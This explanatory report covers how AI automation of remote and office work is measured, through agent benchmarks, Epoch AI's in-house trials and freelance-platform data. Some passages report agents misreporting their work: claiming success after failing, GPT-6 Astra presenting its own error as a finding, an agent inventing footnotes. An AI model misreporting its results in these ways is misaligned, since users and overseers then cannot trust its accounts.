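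Fable 5.2 completed 48 more projects than Opus 5.5, a lead that chance cannot explain. It must have succeeded on at least 48 projects that Opus 5.5 failed, though other agents may have completed some of them. This is a narrower conclusion than that of *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which argues that the result alone establishes that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible for AI. Mowshowitz also notes that Opus 5.5 keeps a slight edge on some tests of office work, so a large gain on the index does not guarantee a gain everywhere.

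### Why the early agents failed

Mazeika and colleagues reviewed the judges' written reasons in roughly 400 evaluations. They found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the agents' submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7 percent, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6 percent, and inconsistencies in 14.8 percent. A submission could have more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other submissions, a house looked different from one view to the next, or a floor plan did not match the client's sketch.

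A person would notice many of these faults on opening the file. The researchers attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result or trying it out. Agents succeeded mostly at work that needed little such checking. They separated vocals from a music track, made sound effects for a retro video game, wrote reports and coded interactive charts. Manus used an image generator to complete a pair of Halloween advertisements for a food business.

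### Better models and better tests

The diagnosis suggests that an agent might do better if something else checked its work. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety added such a check and also changed much of the rest of the test, including the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop.

| Setting | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | One hour by default for agents using Scale AI's computer-use scaffold | 24 hours |
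| Cost of an attempt | $2.34 on average, never above $30 | Up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Scaffold | OpenHands, Scale AI's own, or the one built into a commercial agent | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with added tools for using a mouse and keyboard |
| Software and hardware | Command-line tools or a basic desktop, with AI image, speech and video generators for some agents | A desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when needed |
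| Checking | Mostly left to the agent | A separate critic agent |

The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results and increased the benefit of extra spending, but did not report by how much.

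The update compares the new models in the new setup with the old models in the old one. The rise from 4.17 percent to 15.8 percent therefore reflects both better models and better elicitation, which is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Running Opus 4.6 in the new setup would have helped to separate the two. The original study tested one model, GPT-5, in two scaffolds. It scored 1.7 percent with a command line and 0.8 percent with a mouse and screenshots, a difference of only two projects.

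Comparisons within the July results reveal more about the models. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the same budget and scored only 8.3 and 6.3 percent, so the new setup alone did not bring every recent model near Fable 5's score. Fable 5's budget was three times as large, mainly because Anthropic charged more per token, the unit of text by which AI companies bill. The Center for AI Safety set the budgets high enough that most projects could finish without reaching them.

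Anthropic's table gives no scaffold or budget for November. It labels Fable 5.2's score "high effort", while the other models ran at their highest available effort, so the 41.3 percent may understate what Fable 5.2 can do. If Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in the same way, most of the rise from 17.9 to 41.3 percent came from the model. There is some indirect support for this, since Fable 5.1 scored only slightly higher than Fable 5 had in July, which would be surprising if the November setup had been far more generous.

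Larger budgets also affect whether a client would want to use the agent. If every Fable 5 attempt had cost the full $150, each success would have cost about $950, more than the mean project price. The actual cost was lower because most attempts were meant to finish under the limit, and a client could also save money by giving the agent only the kinds of work it does well. At Fable 5.2's success rate, $150 attempts would cost about $360 per success, which is still above the median project price of $200 and doesn't include the time the client spends checking failed attempts.

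### Why people still do the judging

At the original average of 11.4 minutes per evaluation, three judges would need a combined 137 hours or so to assess one agent on all 240 projects. Mazeika and colleagues expected this time to grow as agents' mistakes became harder to spot. To make the index cheaper and faster to update, the Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge, an AI agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work.

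The developers adjusted the judge until its pass rate on four earlier agents matched the human judges' combined rate of 3.3 percent. They then tried it on two models it had not assessed before. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, while the human judges passed 6.25 percent and 8.33 percent. An index based on this judge would have shown a jump from about 3 percent to about 18 percent, and most of that increase would have been the judge's error.

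According to the Center for AI Safety, this is because judging requires the same skills that agents lack. For example, a judge has to open GPT-5.5's 3D model in the right program and inspect it to find out that the bathroom picture did not come from that model. The automatic judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it can help show which of two agents is better. OpenAI likewise does not consider the automatic grader for GDPval, its test of office tasks, a full substitute for experts.

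A client who looks only at the picture could accept the work and not discover this failure until a builder needs the model. Sales of AI work could then rise faster than its quality, at least until clients learned to check.

### Project length does not predict failure

Some researchers measure an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which holds reasonably well in coding. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly for projects that took professionals longer.

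Its examples help to explain why. A skilled musician can transcribe a piece of music fairly quickly, and a person can easily play a new game to test it, but agents could do neither. Yet in minutes they finished some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours. What an agent has to see, hear or operate may affect its success more than how long the work would take a person.

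The finding rests on few successes. Completion times are available for 84 percent of the projects, or about 200. Splitting these into four groups by length would put about 50 projects in each, and Fable 5's success rate in each group would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. That uncertainty could obscure a modest decline, but probably not a steep one. The professionals also reported their own hours, often in round numbers.

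Even so, the result weakens the case for warning signs based on project length. Sarma and colleagues' trigger, for example, is agents finishing software projects that last several weeks, but an agent that could do this might still fail at an afternoon's work in audio or architecture.

### How much remote work the score covers

A score of 41.3 percent does not mean that AI can do 41.3 percent of remote work, because each project counts equally, whatever its price, and the choice of categories raises the score in some ways and lowers it in others. Mazeika and colleagues also found that O\*NET, the database behind most exposure scores, describes long-term occupations too broadly to classify freelance projects. Multiplying the automation rate by the 34 percent of O\*NET tasks that GPT-4o labeled as remote therefore does not give a sound estimate of the share of all work that AI can do.

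Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI system with a very high score could leave displaced workers with fewer jobs to move to than earlier waves of automation did. Electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but those people could retrain for work that calculators could not do. An AI system that did all current remote work, without its developers having tuned it to the test, would probably have many of the general skills that people use to learn new jobs. It could then take over new kinds of remote work as they appeared. This argument applies only to scores near 100 percent, and even then the index would not cover work with clients or in teams.

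Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to correlate with real usefulness. They also warn that its projects are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can automate a whole profession. The index's creators contributed to this by asking the freelancers for any files or explanations missing from a brief, then giving the agents the completed version. A freelancer on a live project would have to notice what was missing and ask the client for it.

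## Testing agents on office tasks and in real workplaces

In February 2026, the best AI systems scored 74 percent on OpenAI's GDPval test, 30 percent on recruiting company Mercor's APEX-Agents, and 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index. All three tests are meant to measure how well AI does paid work on a computer. The scores differ because the tests cover different kinds of work, give agents different material, and count success differently. Epoch AI has since tested agents on tasks from its own office, where the graders already know what they expect of an employee.

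### GDPval: producing a document from complete instructions

OpenAI built GDPval around 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list and find the relevant World Health Organization standards online. In another, a service representative at a government agency has to answer an email about a retirement savings plan. The tasks took professionals an average of seven hours, according to Brand and Burnham, who reviewed all three tests for Epoch AI.

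Experts compare the AI's files with a professional's and choose the better ones or declare a tie. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 percent of these comparisons and tied 14 percent, for a total of 74 percent. The leading model in OpenAI's original GDPval study, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47 percent, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI.

GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74 percent means that it lost 26 percent of its comparisons with professionals, and the judges preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred the professional's. Losing a comparison does not make the work unusable, since two equally good professionals would each lose half the time if the judges never declared a tie. GDPval is therefore good evidence that AI can match professionals at producing a fully specified document. It does not show whether an employer could do without the professional,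 who often has to work out what document the client needs.

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks GDPval has already failed as a leading indicator of automation. Ho wrote in February 2026 that AI reached parity with the experts soon after the test came out, yet its economic effects remained small. But a few months without large effects could mean either that the test is misleading or that its lead time is longer than a few months. Ho's objection will become stronger if high scores persist for years and employers still need as many people for this kind of work.

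GDPval also becomes a worse test as it ages. More than half of its tasks depend on web research, and about 5 percent assume a date that has passed. One requires a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

### APEX-Agents: finding the right material first

APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, each of which takes an expert about two hours. An agent receives a clear question, but it has to find the answer in a set of folders that also contains duplicates, half-finished work and documents about other clients. For example, it may have to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under EU privacy law when the folders also hold the privacy laws of other countries. A language model then checks the answer against a list of facts it should contain.

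An APEX-Agents task takes a person less than a third as long as a GDPval task, yet the best score in February 2026 was less than half as high. Two likely reasons are that the folders were cluttered and that Mercor's experts used language models to revise the tasks and make them harder. Brand and Burnham could not tell how unrepresentative of real work these revisions made the tasks. The scaffold may also have lowered scores by giving models 79 separate tools to manage, many of which only repackaged software the models could already use.

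When Mercor introduced the test, Google's Gemini 3 Flash led with 24 percent, according to BusinessGhana's *Are AI agents ready for the workplace*. Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the record to 30 percent by February 2026. The leaderboard on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page later showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 percent and Opus 5.5 at 73.5 percent, each with a margin of error of almost five points. But the page links to version 1.1 of the test, so changes to the tasks or grading may explain part of the jump from 30 percent. The two scores should not be plotted as a single trend unless someone runs an older model on the new version.

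Mercor publishes all the tasks, so they could also end up in a model's training data, and scores on them could then exaggerate how well an agent would handle a new client's files. Results on BrowseComp, which measures how well agents find obscure information on the web, suggest how large this effect might be. Opus 5.5 scored 88.5 percent on the original test and 60.5 percent on a version that Mercor extended with new questions, though the new questions may simply be harder.

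Even a perfect score would show competence in only part of the work in these professions. Banks pay junior bankers to find the right figures and build spreadsheets, so an agent that can do both could reduce the number of junior bankers a bank needs. But the test does not include persuading a client to accept a valuation or taking responsibility for it.

### Time horizons and the use of a screen

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which does not depend on one fixed set of tasks. Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI system can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50 percent. In February 2026, Ho expected the horizon for software tasks to reach about one day by the end of the year, and estimated that it was doubling roughly twice a year.

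Agents' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen than when they worked on software tasks. A model that could handle five-hour software tasks might manage only three minutes of screen-based work. Horizons for the two kinds of work were growing at about the same rate. At two doublings a year, a gap of 40 to 100 times (5.3 to 6.6 doublings) means that screen-based work would trail software by about 2.7 to 3.3 years. A forecast that applied the software figure to all remote work would therefore predict substitution in much ordinary office work about three years too early.

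Agents have since become better at using a screen. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well agents operate ordinary computer programs, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took roughly 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Scores on a fixed test do not convert into time horizons, so these results do not show whether the three-year gap has narrowed. Agents can also avoid the screen when a program accepts commands directly.

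A 50 percent horizon is a poor guide to when an employer could replace a worker, because an agent that fails half its day-long tasks still needs a person to find the failures. The measure is more useful for comparing the pace of progress across kinds of work, provided that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which was not the case on the Remote Labor Index.

### What the tests leave out

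GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give an agent exactly the material it needs for a task. Office employees often have to search several systems for it while handling other tasks. APEX-Agents reproduces some of these conditions, but Brand and Burnham point out that all three tests isolate the task from the company's policies, procedures and strategy. The developers also removed confidential and personal information, which may have made the material simpler than real business records.

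In all three tests, the agent reads the instructions, works alone and submits its files once. People usually ask questions, show a draft and revise it. One-attempt scores can understate what agents do under supervision, because an agent might fix its work after a single comment from the client. They can also overstate how well agents would cope with an incomplete request.

The type of product explains the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index better than the quality of the instructions does. GDPval mostly requires text and office documents, while the index contains many videos, 3D models and designs, which AI handles less well. Windfall Trust attributed the gap mainly to underspecified freelance briefs, but that cannot be the main reason, since the index's creators checked the briefs and filled in missing information. A remote-work indicator should therefore report results for each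 type of product separately, because a single average would mostly reflect how many of each type the test's designers had included.

A newer test, AA-Briefcase, shows how much harder office work becomes for agents when the context is realistic. The testing company Artificial Analysis built the test's projects, which represent several weeks of work, from thousands of Slack messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 satisfied the largest share of the grading criteria but met all of them on only 3 percent of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria. The low score reflects both the messy files and the strict grading, since one missed criterion fails a task.

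Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval and another broad test, Agents' Last Exam, for selecting fields by their share of GDP or from the O\*NET list of occupations. They argue that the best models will matter most in a few demanding fields and won't be worth their price for much other work. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, quantitative trading and materials science, and deliberately omits industries such as government and real estate. When GDPx came out on November 1, 2026, Opus 5.5 led with 12 percent. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3 percent and Fable 5.2 16.4 percent.

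Kan and colleagues' argument is good for comparing the strongest models, but not for measuring substitution. Most remote workers do not design chips, and a cheap model that can do routine office work could replace more paid hours than an expensive one that can do some advanced research. The broad selection in GDPval and Agents' Last Exam is therefore an advantage for measuring substitution. GDPx also records a failure when a model's safety restrictions stop it from attempting a task in biology or cybersecurity. This is appropriate for measuring what customers can buy, but it can hide what the model could do without the restrictions.

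### One researcher's attempt to hand over his job

In February 2026, Ho tested AI agents more directly by giving them three tasks from his own job. Epoch AI reported that he spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task so that the results would reflect how he would use AI on an ordinary working day. He judged each result by whether he would use it in practice.

For the interactive web page, Claude Code had to reproduce an existing tool that lets readers explore Epoch AI's model of automation and economic growth, which has more than forty parameters. The page it produced worked, but lacked a feature for comparing scenarios, and many of the predictions differed greatly from the original's. The graphs were attractive, and a reader could easily have believed them.

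For the article, Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write up the results of a forecasting survey and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The revised version added the graphs and links missing from the first draft, but it also introduced new mistakes, and the prose was still stiff. Ho would have had to start again, so the AI saved no time, and writing the comments added work.

Publishing a finished article was the dullest task, and it usually took Ho about two hours. Claude had trouble copying the text out of Google Docs. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text into the newsletter service Substack but left out some footnotes and made up the others. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. An employer has to consider how much harm such an error could do as well as how often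 it happens.

Ho then estimated when an AI would complete each task well enough for him to use the result.

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the interactive web page | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on both sites | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho based the first estimate partly on METR's time horizons, since the web page was a well-defined software task that he thought would take a person several days. He found no comparable trend for writing and said that forecast was based on intuition. He expected slower progress in writing because AI companies can earn more from coding and measure improvements in it more easily.

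He did not expect to lose his job once AI could do all three tasks. For example, if AI became better than Epoch AI's staff at preparing podcast questions, the staff would still have to follow the guest's answers and think of good follow-up questions. They would then spend more of their time on the work that AI could not do. This is a plausible account of how a job survives when its tasks are automated, but it assumes that the employer wants enough of the remaining work to fill the week.

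The trial involved one worker, who chose tasks he expected to be difficult and judged the results himself, so it cannot support an estimate for other occupations. But his standard is closer to an employer's than comparing two files is. He also dated his forecasts, so anyone can repeat the tasks and see whether progress is faster or slower than he expected.

### The Epoch Automation Reports

Epoch AI expanded the trial in October 2026. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and research project design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received roughly the information a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

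In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders used a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch AI could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent. They did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Models with freely downloadable weights struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

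Epoch AI tested newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, or about 82 percent. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. If Epoch AI kept the same tasks and rubric, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. Fable 5.2's large lead on the Remote Labor Index makes it more likely that this rise was real.

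The two leading models scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index of general benchmarks, but one was more useful in Epoch's own office. GDPx ranks the other model higher. An employer choosing between them would learn more from a trial on its own work than from these results.

AI passed none of the tasks, but Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work, which is the clearest case in these tests of AI moving from a good score to regular use. But if Epoch AI drops each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails. A test meant to track substitution should keep the solved tasks in the total, even though they no longer help to rank new models.

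### Why 65 percent of a rubric is not 65 percent of a job

Some rubric requirements are harder than others. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments. If each of these tasks is worth one point, a model can earn half the points without doing most of the difficult work.

One mistake can also spoil the work that follows. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' responses too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who relied on the report would have reached the wrong conclusion, even if the rest of it had been well organized and clearly written.

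A model's rubric score can be much higher than its chance of completing the whole task. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability p, it meets all ten with probability p^10.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |

Mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks, so a model with an average score of 65 percent would probably complete more tasks than this table implies. Even so, steady progress on individual requirements can leave the number of completed tasks near zero for a long time and then raise it quickly. A rubric score can therefore provide an earlier signal, while the share of completed tasks is closer to what an employer needs to replace a worker. Publishing both would help forecasters anticipate a rise in completed tasks.

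Epoch AI chose 11 activities from the work of many people, so completing every task on its rubric would not amount to doing a whole job. The rubric also doesn't weight the activities by the hours they take. An average of 82 percent therefore does not measure what share of Epoch AI's payroll AI could replace.

### When unfinished work still saves time

Employers can benefit from AI even when its work is imperfect, because a person can correct a good draft and discard a bad one. Suppose a report takes seven hours to write, checking an AI draft takes one hour, and the writer starts from scratch whenever the draft is unacceptable. If a fraction p of drafts is acceptable, the average time is 1 + 7(1 − p) hours. The AI saves time when p exceeds one in seven, or about 14 percent. At 74 percent, the average report would take 2.8 hours.

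Whether AI saves time depends heavily on how long its work takes to check. If the writer needs four hours to verify a draft, AI saves time only when more than 57 percent of drafts are acceptable. Agents also make checking harder by reporting success when they have failed. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a test of work that spans several business applications, describes an analysis in which this happened in 72 percent of failures by Anthropic's Opus, 84 percent by GPT-5.4 and 91 percent by Google's Gemini. Having another copy of the model check the work may not solve the problem, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

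Some work is much easier to check. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to make a program for training AI models run faster, and they could check their progress by timing the program. Those with Fable 5 remained involved throughout but needed only about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a saving of almost half. The ease of checking makes this a favorable case. The pilot also compared two AI models, so it does not measure the gain over working without AI.

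Brand and Burnham expect that if agents score highly on these tests, office workers will spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents. This would augment the people who kept their jobs, but employment could still fall if companies needed fewer hours of work and had no other use for the time saved. An indicator that counted only fully automated tasks could therefore miss an early fall in demand for workers. Tests can measure the hours saved, but data on contracts, hiring and payrolls are needed to show whether employers buy less human work as a result.

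## Reading demand and pay on freelance platforms

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, clients on freelance websites have bought less of the work that AI does best. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork and found that contracts in the category most exposed to AI fell by about 7 percent relative to unexposed work. In the year to March 2026, the gap was almost 10 percent. Unlike benchmark scores, these records measure what clients bought, but clients may also stop hiring for reasons unrelated to AI.

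### Why freelance demand should fall first

A client who buys product descriptions from freelancers can switch to AI by no longer posting the job, while an employer has to dismiss an employee or wait for one to leave. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, who did an early study of Upwork, write in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that freelancers often finish several projects a month. A change in demand can therefore appear in monthly platform data before it affects employment statistics.

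Platforms also record much of the data a researcher needs. Upwork, for example, displays each freelancer's hourly rate, skills, past contracts and ratings. Its clients choose among many people who could do the same job, so if they start to care less about experience and more about price, they will soon hire different people.

But clients can cut freelance spending just as quickly when interest rates rise or business is slow. An early fall in freelance demand may therefore be a false alarm, so researchers need a way to separate the effect of AI from other causes.

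### Difference-in-differences

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. In an invented example, a platform counts its monthly job postings before and after a chatbot is released.

| Kind of work | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, such as writing | 1,000 | 850 | −15% |
| Other | 1,000 | 930 | −7% |
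| Difference | | | −8 points |

Postings for other work fell by 7 percent, perhaps because the economy was weak. If postings for exposed work would have fallen by the same 7 percent without AI, AI accounts for the remaining 8 percentage points. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers check whether the two groups moved together before the release.

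Studies of freelance platforms mostly use logarithms, which give a slightly different figure. Without AI, clients would have posted 930 exposed jobs. They posted 850, which is 8.6 percent fewer. In logarithms, the estimate is ln(0.85) − ln(0.93) = −0.09, which converts to the same 8.6 percent decline using e^(−0.09) − 1.

The method can be badly wrong when people move between the groups. Suppose 30 clients who would once have advertised for a writer now advertise for a video editor, because a chatbot writes their scripts. Without this switch, the totals would have been 880 and 900, and the estimate would have been 2 points. The platform has lost 20 jobs to AI, but the estimate implies 80, because the method counts each switch twice, as a loss in the exposed group and a gain in the other.

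AI can also reduce demand in the comparison group. If AI caused 50 of the 70 losses there, the weak economy accounts for only 20 lost postings in each group, and AI accounts for 130 in the exposed group. An estimate of 80 would then be too low.

Freelancers who change fields distort figures on pay and competition. If writers who have lost clients to AI start bidding for bookkeeping jobs, each bookkeeper wins fewer contracts and may have to lower their rates. AI has then indirectly reduced bookkeepers' earnings too, so comparing the two groups understates the writers' losses.

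### The first months after ChatGPT

Hui, Reshef and Zhou compared Upwork freelancers in fields such as copyediting and proofreading with freelancers in fields they expected early AI tools to affect little. In the first six to eight months after ChatGPT's release, the exposed freelancers' monthly contracts fell by about 2 percent and their monthly earnings by about 5 percent, which implies that the average contract paid roughly 3 percent less. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, released in 2022 before ChatGPT, had an effect of the same size in the fields exposed to them.

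The comparison group included data entry, which was reasonable for the tools of 2022. But OpenAI's 2026 framework places data entry among the jobs at highest risk of automation, so continuing the same comparison today would mean subtracting one group's losses to AI from another's.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found a much larger effect. They collected 1.6 million job postings from a leading platform between September 2021 and August 2023, and grouped them into 1,083 submarkets by the skills required. They compared the submarkets whose work most closely matches what language models can do against the other submarkets. Postings in the exposed submarkets fell by about 20 percent, or 0.221 in logarithms, though the researchers round the raw coefficient to 22 percent. Bids from freelancers fell by about 15 percent. Because bids fell less than postings,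 the average job attracted about 15 percent more bids.

The effect on total spending is less certain because the reported fall is 34.6 percent in the text, but the coefficient in the results table is −0.315, which would mean a fall of about 27 percent.

One study found a 2 percent fall in contracts and the other a 20 percent fall in postings, partly because they measured different things. Hui, Reshef and Zhou, who found the 2 percent fall, measured how much work individual freelancers got. If clients post 20 percent fewer jobs and some freelancers give up, those who remain can keep nearly as many contracts as before. Many postings also never lead to a hire. Anyone building an indicator from platform data should therefore choose the measure in advance, since the choice can change the result by a factor of ten.

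Liu and colleagues also found that freelancers changed fields. Among 132,260 freelancers who bid both before and after ChatGPT's release, the average one moved toward programming, which ChatGPT had made easier to enter. Highly rated freelancers and those who earned the most per bid moved furthest. These moves should have little effect on the estimate for postings, because clients write the postings. The estimates for bids and competition combine ChatGPT's direct effect with the effect of freelancers moving.

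Siddiq and Zhang report that Demirci, Hannane and Zhu also found that ChatGPT reduced postings for jobs prone to automation. Teutloff and colleagues compared skills that AI can replace and skills that it complements with skills that it doesn't affect. Keeping AI-related skills out of the comparison group prevents a boom in those skills from making the losses look larger. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, demand for replaceable skills shifted away from experts, while demand for complementary skills may be shifting toward them.

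### Demand up to March 2026

The early studies ended when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Siddiq and Zhang cover 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each freelancer's exposure using the 2023 measure of work that a language model alone could speed up, then estimated how much more demand fell for freelancers with higher exposure. The 7 percent figure compares translation, the most exposed category, with unexposed work such as audio and music production. The average freelancer was a little under a third as exposed as a translator, so the same estimate implies an average loss of only about 2 percent.

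The gap was 9.6 percent in the last four quarters, which means it averaged about 6 percent over the previous ten. AI models improved greatly between 2023 and early 2026, but the gap widened by only about four points, so substitution on Upwork was growing slowly through March 2026.

Two problems with Siddiq and Zhang's sample could bias their estimate in either direction, but both probably make it too low. They took freelancers' profiles from the site in March 2026, so anyone who had given up and closed their account is missing. They also assigned exposure by the category on the 2026 profile, so a translator who had become a project manager would count as less exposed, and the lost translation work would appear in the wrong group.

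On the other hand, the sample includes only people who had a contract in 2022. If clients have switched to freelancers who joined later, perhaps because AI helps beginners compete, the study overstates how much work AI has taken from freelancers as a whole.

The percentages are also approximate. Freelancers had no contracts in 52 percent of the quarterly records, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researchers used log(1 + contracts). With so many zeros, changes in this measure do not correspond exactly to percentage changes in contracts.

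### Less weight on skill and more on price

AI can lower the value of a skill even while people continue to get work. To look for this, Siddiq and Zhang predicted each freelancer's contracts from four kinds of information: self-description, education and experience, reputation on Upwork, and hourly rate. They fitted a model for each of the 16 combinations and calculated how much each kind of information changed the prediction on average (its Shapley value).

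After ChatGPT's release, the three kinds of information about skill together lost 7.8 percent of their importance in the most exposed category, relative to unexposed work, while price gained 1.1 percent in importance. In the last four quarters, these changes were 10.1 and 1.8 percent. Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditization, because clients seem to treat freelancers more like interchangeable suppliers.

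Demand moved toward cheaper freelancers. In the last four quarters, the gap in demand between expensive and cheap freelancers narrowed by 7.9 percent more in the most exposed category than in unexposed work. If price had become more important because clients were using a high rate as a sign of quality, demand should have moved toward expensive freelancers. The data do not show whether the same client now chooses differently, so the change may still come from a different mix of clients, for example if those who cared most about quality were the first to leave.

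Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers with the best records lost more contracts and earnings than others in the same field. They attribute this to AI helping weaker freelancers produce work of similar quality. If they are right, AI augments weaker freelancers but also reduces the quality advantage that stronger ones could charge for. A count of jobs replaced would not capture this loss.

### Small jobs are disappearing

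On Upwork's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, managers said AI had made clients less active on small contracts ($500 or less), according to Barchart's *Upwork Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. Chief executive Hayden Brown described AI's overall effect as "marginally a net headwind" but expected it to help the company in the long run.

By August, Upwork's managers were more worried. They had earlier identified about 10 percent of client spending on the platform as more exposed to automation, and PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that Brown said this part was shrinking faster than expected. Upwork's shares fell by roughly 20 percent after the announcement. The admission is more credible than Upwork's marketing because it was bad news for the company, though a manager may also find it easier to blame AI than to admit losing clients to a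 competitor.

The managers also described problems other than AI. Worries about war had slowed larger contracts, and clients had mentioned tariffs, energy prices and interest rates, according to index.vn's *Upwork Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. Upwork was also getting fewer new clients because of changes to Google search. Those changes are partly an effect of AI, but fewer clients finding Upwork does not show that AI is replacing freelancers.

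Counts of postings suggest a much larger decline. The data company Vollna examined more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found falls in 11 of 12 main categories, including 32 percent in writing and 20 percent in translation. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports these figures in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3 percent and all projects by 19.1 percent.

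Upwork (2026) reported $987.1 million in client spending for the first quarter, about the same as a year earlier, and a 3.6 percent decline in the second. So over the half-year, clients spent only about 2 percent less, even though they posted about a fifth fewer projects. The missing projects were probably small or would never have led to a hire. Beginners looking for a first client would notice the drop in postings far more than Upwork's investors.

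### AI-related work and larger budgets

AI has also created freelance work. Clients hire people to build AI agents, advise on using them, turn AI-written code into a working website or correct machine translations. On November 10, 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint report on this demand, with data to April 2026. Its price findings appear in Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026):

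- Fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher for AI-related postings than for others in the same field and month.
- Hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, taking the midpoint of the range that the client posted.
- Freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days.

The budgets are larger mainly because the projects are larger. Clients offer almost the same hourly rate. OpenAI and Upwork also found clients combining tasks in new ways. A client who once hired a writer, a designer and a programmer separately may now hire one person for all three jobs, with AI's help. That person gets a bigger budget than any of the three did, but the client may spend less in total.

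An earlier Upwork report, *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace*, stated in 2025 that freelancers doing AI-related work earned over 40 percent more per hour than those doing other work. This figure is probably so much higher than 1.5 percent largely because AI-related work is concentrated in fields that already paid well, such as software. A translator who moves into AI development may earn more, but one who just adds "AI" to a profile is unlikely to get a 40 percent raise.

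Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports that, according to Upwork, freelancers who used coding skills for at least a quarter of their work were earning 11 percent more for the same jobs than in November 2022. US consumer prices had risen by about 8 percent in that time, so unless Upwork adjusted for inflation, most of the increase only offset higher prices.

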